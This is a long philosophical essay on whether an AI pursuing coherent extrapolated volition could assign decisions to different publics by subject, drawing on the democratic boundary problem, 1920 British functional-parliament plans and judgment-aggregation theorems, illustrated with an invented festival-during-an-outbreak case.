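# How to divide an AI's decisions by subject when they affect health, the economy and culture at once

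## Why dividing an AI's decisions by subject is a problem

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on people's idealized values rather than their instructions, meaning what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, published the idea in 2004 and meant it to include the values of all living humans. In a variant, the people whose values count would change with the subject. Health decisions would follow the idealized values of the people whom health decisions concern, and economic decisions would follow those of a different group. This fits the common intuition that a decision belongs to the people who have to live with it. But the variant works only if there is some way to tell which subject a decision falls under, and many important decisions fall under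 several.

### Idealized values, and whose they are

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains what he means by "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would do what Fred said but would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense of wanting in which Fred wanted box B all along.

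Later in the essay comes a harder case than missing facts. Fred intends to kill a man called Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. This is a rationalization, and his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. An AI that worked out how Fred would see the plan if he had less hatred would find that he would look back on it in horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This process, called extrapolation, therefore draws on a person's wish to be better as well as on facts and thinking time. It also includes the influence that people would have on one another as they matured together.

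Next the AI has to combine billions of these results. Yudkowsky wants it to look for coherence, which roughly means strong agreement that isn't offset by strong disagreement. The strength of a preference matters as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm preference among 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one among 60 percent. He also proposes that blocking something should take less agreement than steering everyone towards something. By the end of the same section, he had doubts about fixing such rules in advance and largely treated them as things humanity could settle for itself later. Where idealized people still disagree, the AI mostly doesn't intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, describes an AI that protects everyone from a catastrophe almost nobody wants but lets people choose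 their own pizza toppings.

None of this can begin until someone has said who the people are. Arbital calls them the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base is humanity as it exists today, which could then decide for itself whether to admit, say, chimpanzees. Why not include all mammals from the start? Arbital's first reply is that if humans ought to give weight to animals, idealized humans will come to see it. Another is that nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want, and it might be awful. Arbital concedes that both replies would serve just as well for shrinking the base to the people who build the AI. What stops the slide is a more political consideration. Living people make up a simple, obvious group that takes in everyone with a part in present politics, and anyone outside a smaller group would have good reason to fight it. The dead will not complain. (Small children and uncontacted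 tribes can't complain either, but they stay in, partly because they will be around to live in the result.)

A commenter on the same page doubts that the line is so obvious and imagines people who would draw it elsewhere: a rich woman who wants people weighted by their present influence, a traditionalist who wants to count every human who ever lived, and a mother of many children who speaks up for future generations.

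All these rivals use the same base for every decision, whereas an issue-specific base changes with the kind of decision the AI is making. A defender of the single base can reply that it already achieves much of the same effect. Arbital argues that a small group who strongly oppose hurting animals should be able to prevent it when everyone else hardly cares. The people who care most about a question then carry more weight on it, and nobody has to sort questions by subject. This favours the simpler design, but it also gives more weight to people who care intensely about things that barely affect them, such as how strangers dress or worship.

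### A different public for every decision

Democratic theorists call the general difficulty the boundary problem. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, describes it as the question of who should have a right to take part in which democratic decision. Theorists call the group with that right a demos, or a public.

A vote can't easily settle who gets a say in a decision, because someone would first have to settle who votes in that vote, and so on. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory has no answer of its own. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that nobody needs to vote on whom a decision affects, because we can work that out from a theory of people's interests and some idea of the consequences. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*,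 imagine a monarch who lays down fair voting rules just before giving up power. The people then debate freely and vote unanimously, and their decision looks democratic even though nobody voted on the rules. That seems right, and it makes the regress a less serious problem than it first appears. Arrhenius's reply, however, makes the answer depend on the theory of interests.

Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle as the answer. Fung and Gray (2024) give a plain version of it in *The All-Affected Principle*, under which everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Arrhenius uses the example of the school board of Waco, Texas. The curriculum there is no business of Icelanders, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use is, if it damages the ozone layer. Two decisions involving the same teachers in the same town can therefore have different publics.

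The philosopher Robert Nozick objects that a person's choice of spouse may deeply affect a rejected suitor, who still has no right to a say in it. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024) adds the example of candidates for an academic job, who have more at stake than anyone on the hiring committee but don't belong on it. In Valentini's view, a decision's effects on people more often bear on what the deciders should consider than on who should decide.

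Issue-specific bases could also all grow to include almost everyone. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) describes a circle that the philosopher Robert Goodin noticed: whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who makes it. Goodin avoids the circle by counting everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for almost any decision is almost the whole world. For an AI, that would bring back Yudkowsky's single base. Keeping bases that differ by subject therefore requires counting only the more serious effects. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, does this by counting effects on people's chances to develop their abilities and to govern their own lives, which excludes effects such as failing to get a seat at a new film.

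Under the narrower test, as Whelan and the political scientist Robert Dahl both observed, the principle would call for a new set of participants for every decision. In an example that Fung and Gray repeat, Dahl described three residents of one city whom school decisions affect in one way and zoning decisions in quite another, which raises the question of whether two of them should have a vote on one and not on the other. Arrhenius grants that nobody could run a government like this, but he doesn't think that counts against the principle as an ideal for judging the arrangements people can actually run. An AI might narrow the gap between the ideal and those arrangements, because it would consult models of people instead of holding elections and so could, in principle, use a new base for each decision.

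David Miller, in a paper in the volume that Bowman edited, gives a reason not to form a new group for each decision. The minority in a single vote usually just loses, but over many votes in a stable group, each member can expect to win fairly often. People lose that protection if a new group forms every time. Miller adds that the protection also fails where the same majority always wins. The natural compromise is a standing public for each kind of decision. Warren expects something similar on the international scale, with overlapping publics that mostly deal with a single issue or a bundle of related ones, such as trade, migration or food security. The issue-specific base applies this idea to AI.

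### The hidden premise

Under the all-affected principle, one asks whom a decision affects, but with a standing public for health, one must first ask whether it is a health decision. The proposal assumes that decisions arrive already sorted into domains (health, the economy, culture), so that the only work left is to find the right people for each.

Miller comes close to this point when he separates three questions about any democratic body: who takes part, where and to whom its decisions apply, and which issues it may decide, which he calls its scope. He thinks theorists tend to leave scope out of the discussion, perhaps because they have states in mind and assume that states may decide anything. His example of a body with limited scope is Oxford City Council, which can decide about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services. Uncollected rubbish also affects health,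 though, which is roughly the difficulty with dividing decisions by subject. Replacing the all-affected principle with its main rival, which gives a say to everyone subject to a body's binding decisions, doesn't help. Miller thinks the rival is generally better, but he points out that it presupposes a body whose scope someone has already fixed.

Perry's *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* comes closest to the premise. Perry accepts critics' complaint that the all-affected principle suggests clear choices arriving one after another, and prefers to look at the standing structures in which people make decisions together. This helps with the problem that decisions overlap, but leaves open what makes a decision economic.

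A defender of the premise could borrow Arrhenius's answer to the regress. Perhaps the subject of a decision is also something to find out, with no choice of values involved. If so, a correct sorting should have some recognisable marks. Call a division of all decisions into domains, with each decision in exactly one, a partition. Any town hall with a list of departments has something like one, and a firm enough clerk can make it stick. A principled partition has to do better than that, and three tests seem a fair minimum:

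1. Each decision falls in one domain.
2. Answers in one domain do not depend on answers in another.
3. The result survives an equally accurate redescription of the decision.

Cross-cutting decisions, which have substantial effects in more than one domain, make the first test hard. That test, about dependence, requires what economists call separable preferences, meaning that what a person wants on one question stays the same however the other question is answered. If the economic public wants one thing when the health public answers yes and the opposite when it answers no, the economic public cannot answer until the health public has. If the dependence runs both ways, neither can go first. Collecting the answers separately and combining them does not solve the problem because, by a known theorem, they can contradict one another. The worry about redescription is that if two true descriptions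 of one decision lead to two different publics, whoever writes the description chooses the public.

Real institutions regularly fail these tests but still function, because people can appeal, amend the rules or vote the government out. Mistakes in an AI's starting design may be harder to correct. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would grant each individual's wish without combining the wishes, and rejected it as a starting point. Separate volitions could not combine to redesign the rules that divide them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. Humanity could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one, but not back. His worry about divisions between people applies to divisions between subjects only if no public has authority over the partition, in which case it matters a great deal who draws it.

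### A festival during an outbreak

An invented case illustrates the problem. One AI system runs a city's permits, transport and health notices. After the city has licensed a street-food festival for the coming weekend, an outbreak of respiratory illness begins, and the system has to decide whether the festival goes ahead. The health public (those most at risk from the illness and the hospital staff who would treat them) wants it cancelled. The economic public (stallholders, their suppliers and nearby shops) wants it held, as does the cultural public (the communities whose cooking is on show and the people who come every year). These answers are idealized in that everyone knows how many extra people are likely to fall ill and how much money the stallholders would lose, but they disagree about how much each matters.

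The decision has substantial effects in all three domains. The publics cannot answer separately, because what the stallholders want depends partly on the health notices, which the same system sends out. If it is about to tell residents to stay at home, the stallholders face empty streets and a lot of unsold food, and might prefer an early cancellation. The decision also involves transport, since extra buses would help the stalls but pack the passengers together. It can be accurately described as a decision about whether to withdraw a trading permit, whether a large crowd should gather during an outbreak, or whether the city keeps up a tradition this year.

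Suppose the city stops trying to sort such cases by subject and adopts a rule for them instead. The outcome then depends on the rule, even though the facts and everyone's values stay the same. If the health public has priority, the festival is cancelled. If each public has one vote and the majority wins, the festival goes ahead by two votes to one. If the publics form a joint body that can act only unanimously, they deadlock and the festival keeps its licence.

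Majority rule and the unanimity rule both let the festival go ahead, but for unrelated reasons, and both reasons are flimsy. Unanimity allows it only because the licence came before the outbreak. If the organisers had still been waiting for one, the same deadlock would have stopped them. The majority depends on how many publics there are. Merging the economy and culture into a single domain of "city life" would tie the vote at one each, and splitting health into infection and hospital capacity, with both halves against the festival, would tie it at two each, though nobody would have changed their mind. Giving health priority is harder to manipulate in this way, but it brings back the sorting problem, because someone has to say when a decision is enough of a health matter for the priority to apply, and almost everything a city does makes somebody slightly more or less ill.

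These rules are based on three general remedies. A priority rule gives a cross-cutting decision to one public, or lets one public's answer prevail in a conflict. A joint body lets several publics decide together. Weighted aggregation combines the answers of several people or publics, with some counting for more than others. One vote per public is the special case in which all the weights are equal. If the health public has three votes and the others have one each, the festival is off again; if it has two, the vote is tied. The weights therefore need their own justification, and a common proposal is to base them on what each voter has at stake.

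There is little direct discussion of dividing an AI's decisions by subject in the most obvious sources. Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital takes it up, and the closest either comes is Yudkowsky's passage on partitioning individuals. The volume Bowman edited has a chapter on AI by Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, but they ask whether AIs could ever qualify as members of a public, which is a separate question from whose values an AI should serve. Most of the useful cases come from outside AI, because legislators and judges have had to rule on whether a measure was really about health or really about trade, often with money or power at stake, and they left records of their arguments.

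## Separate parliaments for separate functions: the British proposals of 1920

In 1920 British socialists published rival plans for dividing a whole government by subject. One plan came from Sidney and Beatrice Webb, married social researchers who had done much to shape the Fabian Society and its belief in an efficient socialist state. The other came from G.D.H. Cole, a young Oxford academic and the main theorist of guild socialism. In his encyclopedia article *Guild Socialism* (Cole 1922), he described the movement as an attempt to apply some principles of medieval guilds to modern industry. The Fabians and guild socialists had been quarrelling for years.

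The British proposals of 1920 were based on the view that one parliament could not do everything well, but they differed on whether separate subjects also need separate voters. An issue-specific base raises the same question.

### The Webbs: two parliaments, one electorate

The Webbs thought that the House of Commons already had too much to do, and that a socialist government running whole industries would give it much more. In *A Constitution for the Socialist Commonwealth of Great Britain* they proposed splitting the work between two assemblies of equal rank. As Laski (1925) describes the plan in *A Grammar of Politics*, a Political Parliament would handle defence, foreign relations and justice, while a Social Parliament would look after industry and the public services, a job the Webbs compared to housekeeping.

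The Political Parliament would have a cabinet, much like the existing one. The Social Parliament would work through committees whose chairs need not agree with one another, as the London County Council did. It would set policy for the industries without running them. *Representation without Democracy* (1954) quotes the Webbs' rule that a committee could confer with the board running an industry but not interfere with its discretion.

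The Webbs divided subjects between two parliaments, but the same voters would elect both in much the same way, so a coal miner and a retired admiral would each have a say on the mines and the navy. The Webbs chose this partly because they distrusted groups that govern their own affairs. Wright quotes their "homely adage" that nobody can be trusted to judge his own case. They expected workers who controlled an industry to exploit everyone who depended on it.

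Both parliaments would need money, but the Webbs gave the Social Parliament all the financial powers of the Commons. The Political Parliament would work out what it needed for the army and the courts and submit a request, which the Social Parliament could accept or reject but apparently not amend. After a rejection the two sides would confer. If that failed, they would sit together and vote as one body, and if they were still deadlocked, the voters could settle the matter in a referendum or elect both parliaments again. So the most serious disputes would go to a joint body very like the old House of Commons, in which the parliament with more members would have an advantage.

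The Webbs had a neater answer for some overlaps. As Laski reports, the Social Parliament could organise public services as it liked but would need the Political Parliament's agreement before it could compel people to use them. Under that rule, the Social Parliament could open smallpox vaccination clinics, while the Political Parliament would decide whether anyone had to attend. Splitting a cross-cutting decision this way works well enough if the clinics are worth opening either way. But the right number of clinics depends on how many people have to come, so the Social Parliament cannot sensibly finish planning them until the Political Parliament has decided whether to make attendance compulsory.

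### Cole: a vote for each function

Cole (1920) argued in *Social Theory* that a representative can stand only for a purpose that a group of people share, such as running a railway or getting decent bread, and not for a person as a whole. He thought Parliament represented hardly anyone on any subject because it claimed to represent everyone on all of them. He wanted a separate representative body for each main function of society, with its own laws and executive. People would have "as many votes as interests", but only one vote on each. When critics complained about the amount of voting this would require, he replied that anyone too bored to vote on a subject could leave it to those who cared.

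Cole thought at least three kinds of association were essential, leaving churches for separate treatment. Vocational bodies would represent people as producers, and what he called "appetitive" bodies would represent them as consumers and users. Political bodies would deal with the relations that arise simply from living in the same place. A railway clerk might therefore vote with other railway workers about running the line, with other passengers about the service, and with neighbours about the town. Cole admitted that he could hardly define the political function. His political category includes both the County Borough of Smethwick and the Anti-Vaccination League, so a campaign about a medical procedure counts as political.

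*Guild Socialism Re-stated* applies the idea to a town, and its list of bodies looks rather like a modern list of domains. Guilds would organise the people who do the work, including those in education and health. Counterpart councils, including a Health Council and a Cultural Council, would represent the people who use the results.

If a question affected people in only one capacity, the body for that function would settle it alone. Shared questions would go to a joint congress of the essential bodies, which Cole called a commune in the later book. He compared it to a court of appeal because it would normally wait for a dispute instead of proposing laws. But it would also divide resources among the functions, so it would handle tax and spending from the start, and it would decide which body should do a job that two bodies claimed. Cole also gave the congress the courts, the police and the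 armed forces, because no single function could safely hold the means of force.

Cole believed that an association's function has to grow out of the purposes its members formed it for. But someone still has to select among those purposes and fit them together, so functions cannot simply be discovered. He says this selection cannot be purely scientific, because it depends on what kind of society a person wants. He and a columnist on the conservative *Morning Post* would draw up different lists. He expected "wigs on the green", an old expression for a brawl, once people began to discuss the function of any particular association.

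Cole changed his own list within months of publishing the first edition of *Social Theory* in March 1920. By October, in the preface to the second edition, he had decided that some jobs he had given to the state only needed a body that everyone belongs to, and that several such bodies might share them. This brought him closer to the Webbs, because the whole town would choose both the Health Council and the Cultural Council.

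Britain adopted neither plan, so they can be judged only on the arguments for and against them. *The Attitude of the Labour Party to Reform of Parliament* (Thomas, 1974) shows that Labour, the party most likely to take up the plans, continued to believe in the ordinary Parliament.

### Whether the functions stay apart

Laski observes that the Webbs' two parliaments could not work entirely separately, because some decisions of each would affect matters assigned to the other. A tariff on foreign steel concerns both foreign policy and industry. A war needs factories and railways as well as soldiers, and the Political Parliament could declare one that the Social Parliament refused to pay for.

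Later planners had the same trouble over money. A writer in The Spectator (1931) proposed dividing both legislation and administration by subject between two assemblies, each with its own executive. Answering critics there three weeks later, the writer called finance the most important objection and suggested giving the new assembly its own defined sphere of taxation. That would prevent some quarrels over the budget, but the two assemblies could still draw on the same household's income through different taxes. *Functional socialism*, a later book, abandoned equality between the chambers. It reserved political work for the Commons and economic work for a functional chamber, with a priority rule that gave the Commons the last word when they clashed.

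Laski also objects to proposals for a second chamber made up of trades and professions. He argues that nobody could say how to divide the seats among the professions, and that a member elected by doctors has no special wisdom about currency and banking. These objections mostly don't apply to Cole's separate bodies, since his doctors would be voting on medicine. But they do apply to the joint congress, where the health delegates have to vote on budgets and policing, and someone has to decide how many of them there should be.

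Marxists went further and argued that the economic structure of society determines everything else, which would make separate political or cultural functions a sort of illusion. Cole accepted most of this as a description of capitalism. Employers and unions did carry their fight into Parliament, and he thought the state largely did what the owners of industry wanted. He called this a perversion of function, though, and expected it to fade if people became roughly equal economically. His reply explains why wealth need not corrupt a health body, but it doesn't settle who should decide the steel tariff, because two honest bodies in an equal society would both still have a claim to decide it.

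Cole proposed to handle genuine overlaps partly through the congress and partly by letting boundaries develop over time. He wanted people to draw the main boundaries carefully, from experience where they could, and to leave the minor ones loose, because boundaries that were too exact would stop an association from growing into the work it would be needed for later. This is sensible advice for bodies that can renegotiate, but it means that not every decision is assigned in advance. Wright, who is generally sympathetic, thinks Cole made coordination between the groups look deceptively easy because he tended to define each group by the proper performance of its function, which left little room for conflict between them.

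Older theorists had divided government into making laws and carrying them out. Cole pointed out that modern problems are too complicated for this division, because Parliament cannot foresee every case and ends up letting ministers write many of the rules. He concluded that government should be divided by function instead. But complicated problems also involve several subjects at once, so his critics could use the same argument against dividing government by function.

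The most damaging argument came in 1946 from Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In *The Proverbs of Administration* he examined the standard advice that each department should have a single purpose. Simon's example is a typist who moves her fingers to type, types to produce a letter, and produces the letter to answer an inquiry. Writing the letter is both the purpose of the typing and a means of answering the inquiry. Whether an activity counts as a purpose or a means therefore depends on where in the chain one stops.

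Simon therefore argued that no organisation has a single purpose in any absolute sense. Whether people treat something as one function depends a good deal on whether their language has a single word for it. He criticised an official British committee of 1918, whose members included Beatrice Webb, for recommending that departments be organised by service without explaining how to recognise a service. The committee assumed that specialists do better work together, but Simon saw no proof that a child health unit would do worse work in a department of child welfare than in a department of health.

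Inspecting a food stall has the same structure. The inspector checks the fridge so that the meat stays cold and customers don't fall ill, which lets them go to work and come back to the market. Health is one step in this chain and trade is another. Cole can answer that the associations people have actually formed fix his functions at a particular level, which does give him a place to stop. A designer who gives an AI a new list of domains has no such history to rely on, so the level depends on the words the designer chooses.

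### Why one public might do better

None of this shows that a single public would be better, but Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, gives a reason to think so. He argues that people who share a society need to accept losses on some questions in return for gains on others, and that they can do so only if the same people decide both. A public that changes with the issue prevents such trade-offs. He also argues that where nearly all of people's basic interests are closely connected, their stakes in the whole run of decisions may be roughly equal even though their stakes in any single decision differ, which supports giving everyone an equal vote on everything.

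An example with invented numbers shows how the loss comes about. Suppose a health public of patients sets crowd limits at a market, and an economic public of stallholders decides which streets the stalls may use. A strict limit benefits the patients by 2 and harms the stallholders by 5. Keeping stalls off the hospital road benefits the patients by 5 and harms the stallholders by 2. If each public decides its own question and considers only its own interests, the limit is strict and the stalls stay on the hospital road. The patients are up 2 and the stallholders are down 5. If they swapped concessions, the limit would be relaxed and the road cleared, leaving the patients up 5 and the stallholders down only 2. Each group would be 3 better off by its own reckoning, so we can judge the swap better without comparing a patient's gain with a stallholder's.

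A defender of functional publics can say that the two publics should talk to each other. That is a reasonable reply if they are standing bodies that can make promises and remember them. It fails if a public forms for one decision and then dissolves, and Christiano's argument is strongest against publics of that kind. The defender can also say that people need something to trade with. If the patients are 3 percent of the city, a majority can usually ignore them on both questions, so in a single public they have little to rely on except the majority's goodwill. If they control crowd limits, they have something to offer the stallholders.

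Trades in a large assembly can also benefit the people who arrange them at everyone else's expense, which is why many American states restrict bundling measures on ballots. Cole would deny that a voter who chooses one member of Parliament for all purposes has agreed to any particular trade. Wright illustrates the intuition behind Cole's position with coal mines, since how they are run affects everyone but affects the miners in a special way.

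Christiano's argument seems to me strongest as a case for an authority that can decide several questions together. That authority would not have to decide everything, and Cole's congress is one attempt to create such a body.

### The festival goes to the congress

Under the Webbs' plan, the decision whether to hold the street-food festival during the outbreak might hardly count as cross-cutting, because stalls, buses and hospitals all look like housekeeping. The Social Parliament could withdraw the permit alone. But an order forbidding people to gather looks like a use of police power and would need the Political Parliament's agreement. Either measure would stop the festival, so who had to agree would depend on how the decision was worded. The people most at risk would have no special say in either parliament.

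Under Cole's plan the traders' side would have granted the licence, and the festival would go ahead unless another body appealed. If the Health Council appealed, the membership of the congress would have to be settled, and *Social Theory* leaves the choice of essential associations to practice. With one delegation each, the caterers, their customers and the Cultural Council might outvote the health workers and the Health Council by three to two. If the customers had no delegation of their own, the vote would be tied. Whether the festival happens would therefore depend on the answer to Laski's question about seats.

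Another difficulty is that nobody chose the delegates to decide how many extra infections a weekend's income is worth, which is what they have to settle. The caterers chose theirs for their knowledge of catering, and the health workers for their knowledge of illness. If nobody can represent a whole person, as Cole insists, it is hard to see whom the congress represents when it weighs one part of people's lives against another.

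A Health Council and a Cultural Council can disagree even when the same residents elect both, since voters may send a cautious nurse to one and an enthusiastic musician to the other. But if an AI consulted residents' idealized values instead, each resident would presumably have one fully considered view about the festival. Asking the resident for it twice, once as a patient and once as a lover of street food, would produce a disagreement only if the AI ignored part of what the resident cares about each time. Separate consultations can therefore make a difference only if the groups consulted contain different people.

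Cole denied, with some reason, that the congress had become the parliament it was meant to replace. Its members would come from bodies that continue between elections and can recall them, and most questions were supposed never to reach it. Legislatures with joint committees, such as the European Parliament when it wrote the EU's AI Act, also combine specialised work with a common decision, though they openly give one assembly the final say. Cole's congress controls the money, the police and the boundaries between the other bodies. The main safeguard against its becoming sovereign in practice is the hope that shared questions will be rare. In a city where one AI system issues the permits, runs the transport and writes the health notices, such questions would come up most days.

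## A committee in which each group decides its own questions

Cole designed his congress for disputes in which two bodies want opposite answers to the same question. Decisions can also conflict when the bodies never answer the same question. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) illustrates this with a committee on climate change.

The committee has to judge whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold (a), whether there will be global warming (b), and whether emissions above the threshold would lead to warming (a → b, or "if a, then b"). Half of the members are experts on emissions, so they decide a. The other half are experts on how the climate responds, so they decide a → b. Nobody has special authority over b, but the committee's constitution requires it to respect any judgment that all its members share.

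| Proposition | Emissions experts | Climate experts | Committee, under its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (emissions are above the threshold) | accept | reject | accept |
| a → b (if they are, warming follows) | reject | accept | accept |
| b (warming is coming) | reject | reject | reject |

Each half of the committee holds consistent views. The emissions experts think that emissions have passed the threshold but that this won't cause warming. The climate experts think that passing the threshold would cause warming but that emissions haven't passed it. Everyone therefore expects no warming. But the committee defers to each half on its own question, so it accepts both that emissions have passed the threshold and that passing it would cause warming, which together imply warming. It must either overrule some of its experts or adopt a conclusion that every member rejects.

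An undivided committee can also contradict itself. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who vote by majority on whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration in 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and whether it will be free of ice. One expert accepts all three propositions, another accepts only the one about the concentration, and the last accepts only the if-then claim. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This problem is milder than the divided committee's, because one of the three experts does believe the conclusion. It is also easier to fix, because the experts can vote on complete sets of answers, and the winning set will at least be consistent (though here, with three different sets, they would need a tie-break).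 The divided committee can't do this without overruling one half on its own subject.

### When two questions are linked

Dietrich and List prove that the climate committee's problem is much more general than this one combination of opinions. Their proof needs only a few definitions.

The agenda is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. A member's judgments are complete if she takes a side on every proposition, and consistent if all the propositions she accepts could be true together. "Accepting" a proposition can mean believing it, as on the climate committee, or wanting to make it true, as when a city decides about a festival. Dietrich and List call a group's authority over a proposition an expert right if it rests on knowledge, and a liberal right if it rests on how much the proposition affects the group. An issue-specific base consists of liberal rights.

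A subgroup is decisive on a proposition if the whole group must accept the proposition whenever all the subgroup's members accept it, and must reject it whenever they all reject it. If the subgroup's members are split, the definition doesn't restrict what the whole group decides.

Two propositions p and q are conditionally dependent if some answer to p (yes or no) and some answer to q clash once we add other propositions from the agenda, even though neither answer clashes with those additions by itself. Writing p* and q* for the two answers and Y for the additions:

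- p* and Y are consistent;
- q* and Y are consistent;
- p*, q* and Y together are inconsistent.

On the climate committee, p* is a, q* is a → b, and Y contains only "not b". An agenda is connected if every two propositions on it are conditionally dependent, as they are on the climate agenda.

Theorem 1 sets three conditions on a rule for combining judgments. The rule must work for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgments, respect unanimous judgments, and make at least two people each decisive on at least one proposition and its negation. A rule that meets these conditions and always gives consistent results exists if and only if the agenda isn't connected. Theorem 2 gives the same result for two subgroups that have no members in common, in place of the two people.

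The proof amounts to rebuilding the climate committee out of whatever propositions are on the agenda:

1. Let subgroup M be decisive on p and subgroup K on q. Because the agenda is connected, there are answers p* and q* and a set Y as described above.
2. Suppose every member of M accepts p* and everything in Y. They can do this consistently, and can fill in the rest of the agenda in any way that keeps them consistent.
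3. Suppose every member of K accepts q* and everything in Y, and everyone outside the two subgroups copies a member of one or the other.
4. The group has to accept p* because M agrees on it, q* because K agrees on it, and Y because everybody does.
5. But p*, q* and Y are inconsistent.

The rule has to work for every combination, including this one. The other half of the theorem concerns two propositions that are not conditionally dependent. One person decides each, and the result also includes whatever everyone agrees on. These judgments can't contradict each other, because a contradiction would make the two propositions conditionally dependent.

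Dietrich and List also show that the impossibility holds on any agenda, connected or not, if the questions assigned to two people are conditionally dependent. A city's full agenda is surely not connected, since the colour of the library's front door probably has no bearing on the dose of a vaccine, whatever else one assumes, but one linked pair of questions across two domains is enough for the result to apply. Giving each side a veto instead of full control doesn't help either, at least if the group has to answer every question, because someone who can reject both "yes" and "no" can always leave only the answer she wants.

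Theorem 2 shows that publics can contradict each other even when each is united, since a subgroup in the theorem prevails only when its members are unanimous. This matters for an AI like Yudkowsky's, which is supposed to act only where people's idealized values largely agree. If such an AI had a separate base for each subject, requiring agreement within each base would not prevent contradictions. The members of each base could agree completely, and everyone could agree completely on whatever links the questions, but the AI could still receive instructions that it could not all follow.

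The proof constructs one combination of judgments for which the rule fails, but real people might rarely arrive at such a combination.

### A festival without a crowd

The street-food festival is one such combination. Let f be "the festival goes ahead" and g be "a large crowd gathers". The cultural public decides f. The health public decides g, because crowds spread infections. Everyone accepts f → g, because the festival is popular.

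| | f | g | f → g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural public | True | True | True |
| Health public | False | False | True |
| City, if each public decides its own question | True | False | True |

Each of the two publics answered only the questions it was entitled to answer, and as a result the AI system that runs the city has orders to hold a popular festival with no crowd.

Dietrich and List use the same pattern in their example of liberal rights. Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read his, and if he does, he wants Prude to read it too, because Prude's disgust would add to his pleasure. Prude would rather neither of them read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd is being exposed to. Each decides about his own reading, so Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both accepted "if Lewd reads it, Prude does too".

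The characters come from the economist Amartya Sen, who introduced the liberal paradox in 1970. In Sen's version there is only one copy of the book. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that Lewd does. Lewd has the right to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Prude has the same right over his own reading, so society ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and under the Pareto principle society prefers whatever everyone prefers, so society's ranking is circular. Even this small amount of individual liberty therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle. Dietrich and List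 derive Sen's result as a special case of Theorem 1, because propositions of the form "x is better than y" make up a connected agenda.

The festival is worse than Sen's case in one respect. If society ignores the wish that Lewd and Prude share, Lewd reads, Prude doesn't, and both are mildly disappointed. But the two publics agree on a fact, that the festival would draw a large crowd, and the city can't ignore it. If we treat that fact as fixed, "the festival goes ahead" and "no large crowd gathers" contradict each other. No rule can then honour both publics' authority in every case, even if it doesn't have to respect unanimity.

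*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) discusses agendas that mix different kinds of judgment, including some that a person or group can make true, and says it is not at all clear how to handle them. It mentions a two-step procedure for groups whose goals depend on their beliefs. For the festival, the city could first establish that holding it means a crowd, and then turn to what people want. This wouldn't help much, because whichever public decided first could leave the other with nothing to decide. The cultural public could do so by choosing the festival, and the health public by ruling out crowds.

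Sometimes a different description of the questions does remove the clash. Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, describes two neighbours, Ann and Bob, who can each paint their house white or yellow. Bob wants his house to match Ann's, and Ann wants hers to differ from Bob's. Suppose each has the right to fix society's ranking of any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own house. The ranking then goes round in a circle, this time without the Pareto principle playing any part. The philosopher Allan Gibbard discovered this version in 1974. But if each instead has the right to choose their own house's colour, the rights are consistent because every pair of colours is possible, though Ann may keep repainting.

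The city could try something similar. The health public would set the largest number of people who may gather in one place, and the cultural public would decide whether to hold a festival within that limit. These answers never contradict each other, but the health public could set the limit at ten, which would in practice rule out a street-food festival. The new description avoids the contradiction by giving the health public the part of the question that mattered. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give the real decision to different people, which a principled partition was supposed to prevent.

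### People who belong to both publics

Theorem 2 assumes that the two subgroups have no members in common. This would be false in most cities, because many people are both at risk from an illness and fond of festivals. Kretz (2021), in *Consistent rights on property spaces*, proves that rights are consistent exactly when, for every critical set of propositions, the groups with rights over those propositions have at least one member in common. A set is critical if it is inconsistent but dropping any one of its propositions would make the rest consistent. The unanimity principle counts as a right that belongs to everybody together.

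For the festival, the critical set is f, "not g" and f → g. One person who belongs to both publics, such as an elderly regular with bad lungs, is enough to prevent the contradiction, because she can't consistently accept all three propositions. At least one of her publics is therefore not unanimous and loses its authority over the question.

With more than two publics, the rights can be inconsistent even if every two publics overlap. Kretz gives the example of a company choosing among three job candidates. The first has sales experience and technical expertise, the second has sales experience and communication skills, and the third has technical expertise and communication skills. Personnel and sales can jointly insist on sales experience, personnel and research on technical expertise, and sales and research on communication skills. Personnel votes for the first candidate, sales for the second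 and research for the third, so both departments with a say over each skill have voted for someone who has it. The company must then hire someone with all three skills, but none of the candidates has all three. Every two of these subcommittees have a department in common, but no department is in all of them. If any one of the skills needed the whole committee's agreement instead, the rights would be consistent.

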